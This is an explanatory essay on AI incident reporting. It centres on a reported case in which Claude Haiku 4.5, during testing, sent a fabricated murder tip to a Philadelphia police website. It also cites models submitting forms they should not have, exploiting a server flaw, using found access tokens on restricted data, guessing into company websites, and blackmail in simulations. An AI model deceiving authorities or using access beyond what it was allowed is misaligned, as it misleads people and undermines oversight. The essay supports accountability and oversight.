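On the night of 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, and one page had a form for tips about the case. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" in the area, although the site gave no description of the killer. It submitted the form with the name and contact boxes empty. Its instructions ruled out logging in, entering personal data and making purchases, but not submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

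Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the website's records had the tip marked as spam and that it never reached the police. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, told the police on 7 or 8 October, and described it and other cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) on 9 October. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable".

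None of the rules would have required a report. The last column gives the deadline that would have applied if the tip had counted, measured from the day Anthropic found it.

| Rule | Why the tip falls outside it | Deadline if it had counted |
|---|---|---|
| Article 73 | Not a high-risk system, and no serious harm | 13 October |
| SB 53 | No death, injury or catastrophe, and the model deceived the police, not its developer | 13 October |
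| RAISE Act | Probably the same reasons as in California | 1 October |
| NHTSA's order | No vehicle, and its equivalent would be a car that ran a red light and hit nothing | 3 October |

Haiku 4.5 may also have been trained with too little computing power to count as a frontier model. If so, California's law would not cover it, regardless of its behavior.

The thresholds would have excluded some worse outcomes too. Suppose detectives had received the tip and questioned an innocent man from that street, who then lost his job. SB 53 would still not have applied, because nobody died or was injured. Article 73 would not have applied either, because sending tips is not one of the AI Act's high-risk uses. If this had happened in Europe, it might have counted as a breach of fundamental rights under the separate reporting duty for the most powerful models, if Haiku 4.5 was one of them.

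Shorter deadlines would have made little difference, because Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and then another nine or ten to tell the police. All these deadlines start when a company learns of an incident or concludes that one has occurred, so none of them gives a company a reason to look sooner.

The same weakness has delayed reports of deaths on the road. Consumer Reports cites a federal investigation of two fatal crashes involving Ford's driver-assistance system. Ford learned of one, in San Antonio, from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other, in Philadelphia, when investigators called a month later. Ford was collecting data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not designed that programme to send crash data. Consumer Reports proposes that manufacturers able to monitor their vehicles should have to identify crashes. NHTSA kept its definition, which already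 counts information from any source but doesn't oblige a company to search for it. An AI developer testing a model on its own computers has even less excuse for not knowing, because it can record everything the model does.

### What near-misses can show

The Philadelphia tip was a near-miss, an event that could have done harm but didn't. A spam filter seems to have prevented the harm, and another police force might not have one. Either way, the cause would be a model with live internet access, a vague task, and instructions that didn't mention forms. Any developer that generates test tasks from random web pages could check its own instructions for that gap if it knew about the case.

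Besides the tip, Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted forms on another government website when it should have stopped before submission. In other cases, models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, or used access tokens they had found to reach restricted data. Anthropic considers these cases much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported earlier, and judged their effect to be minimal. It may be right about each case, but several models working around restrictions in different settings is a pattern, and a regulator that receives reports only of deaths and injuries would miss it.

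For now, outsiders depend on what companies choose to publish. Anthropic published these cases voluntarily, though it didn't name the organisations involved and gave less detail than usual, to avoid exposing flaws in their systems. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of a report in The Verge, Google's Gemini model guessed its way into three real companies' websites during a security test in May 2026, and Google didn't disclose this until the Wall Street Journal approached it. Google says the model stopped each time.

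Public databases fill some of the gap. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that also includes events in which nobody was harmed. For example, its entry *Anthropic Finds Claude AI Can Engage in Deceptive and Harmful Behaviors* (2026) describes a model that resorted to blackmail in simulations. But a public database can't list an event that a company has kept to itself.

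NHTSA refused to collect near-misses because it would increase the burden on companies. The objection is stronger for AI agents than for cars. If a company's agents carried out a million tasks a day, and one in 10,000 ended in some small unauthorised action, the company would have 100 cases a day to report. At NHTSA's two hours a report, writing the reports would take 25 full-time staff. A regulator would also have to read every report.

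A developer could instead report each new kind of near-miss once, then send a regular count of repeats, as the FDA allows for many medical device malfunctions. The first false tip would get its own report, and the next 40 would be counted in a quarterly summary. The summary would also need the total number of tasks so that readers could calculate a rate, just as they need mileage to interpret crash counts.

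### A short report first and a full one later

Companies may report incidents sooner if the first report asks for less. A company that must explain the cause of an incident in its first report has a reason to wait until it knows the cause. Anthropic said it told the police "as soon as our technical review was complete". A short report on 28 September could have given the date, the website, the model and the words it had submitted, all of which Anthropic presumably had in its logs. The police could then have looked for the tip that day. If the tip had reached a detective, those nine or ten days could have mattered.

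NHTSA's order requires a company to report a serious crash within five days of hearing of it, even if the company hasn't verified the facts or disagrees with them. Some commenters wanted the information independently checked, but the agency refused because checking would delay the reports and it wanted them while the evidence was fresh. NHTSA can check the facts itself later, in the cases it chooses to investigate.

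A follow-up report is harder to get than a first report. NHTSA requires an update only if the company receives new information about certain details, such as the severity of an injury or the vehicle's movement before the crash, and the company doesn't have to look for it. The agency expects updates for 9 per cent of driver-assistance crashes and 4 per cent of the serious crashes of automated vehicles. SB 53 lets a developer amend its first report but doesn't require it to. Article 73 is stronger because it requires providers to complete any incomplete report, investigate the incident and correct the fault.

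Some details are worth requiring in the second report because nobody can know them on the first day. By October, Anthropic had built tools to block this kind of behaviour, and in testing they stopped every case it had found. It had also switched off live internet access for its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such actions.
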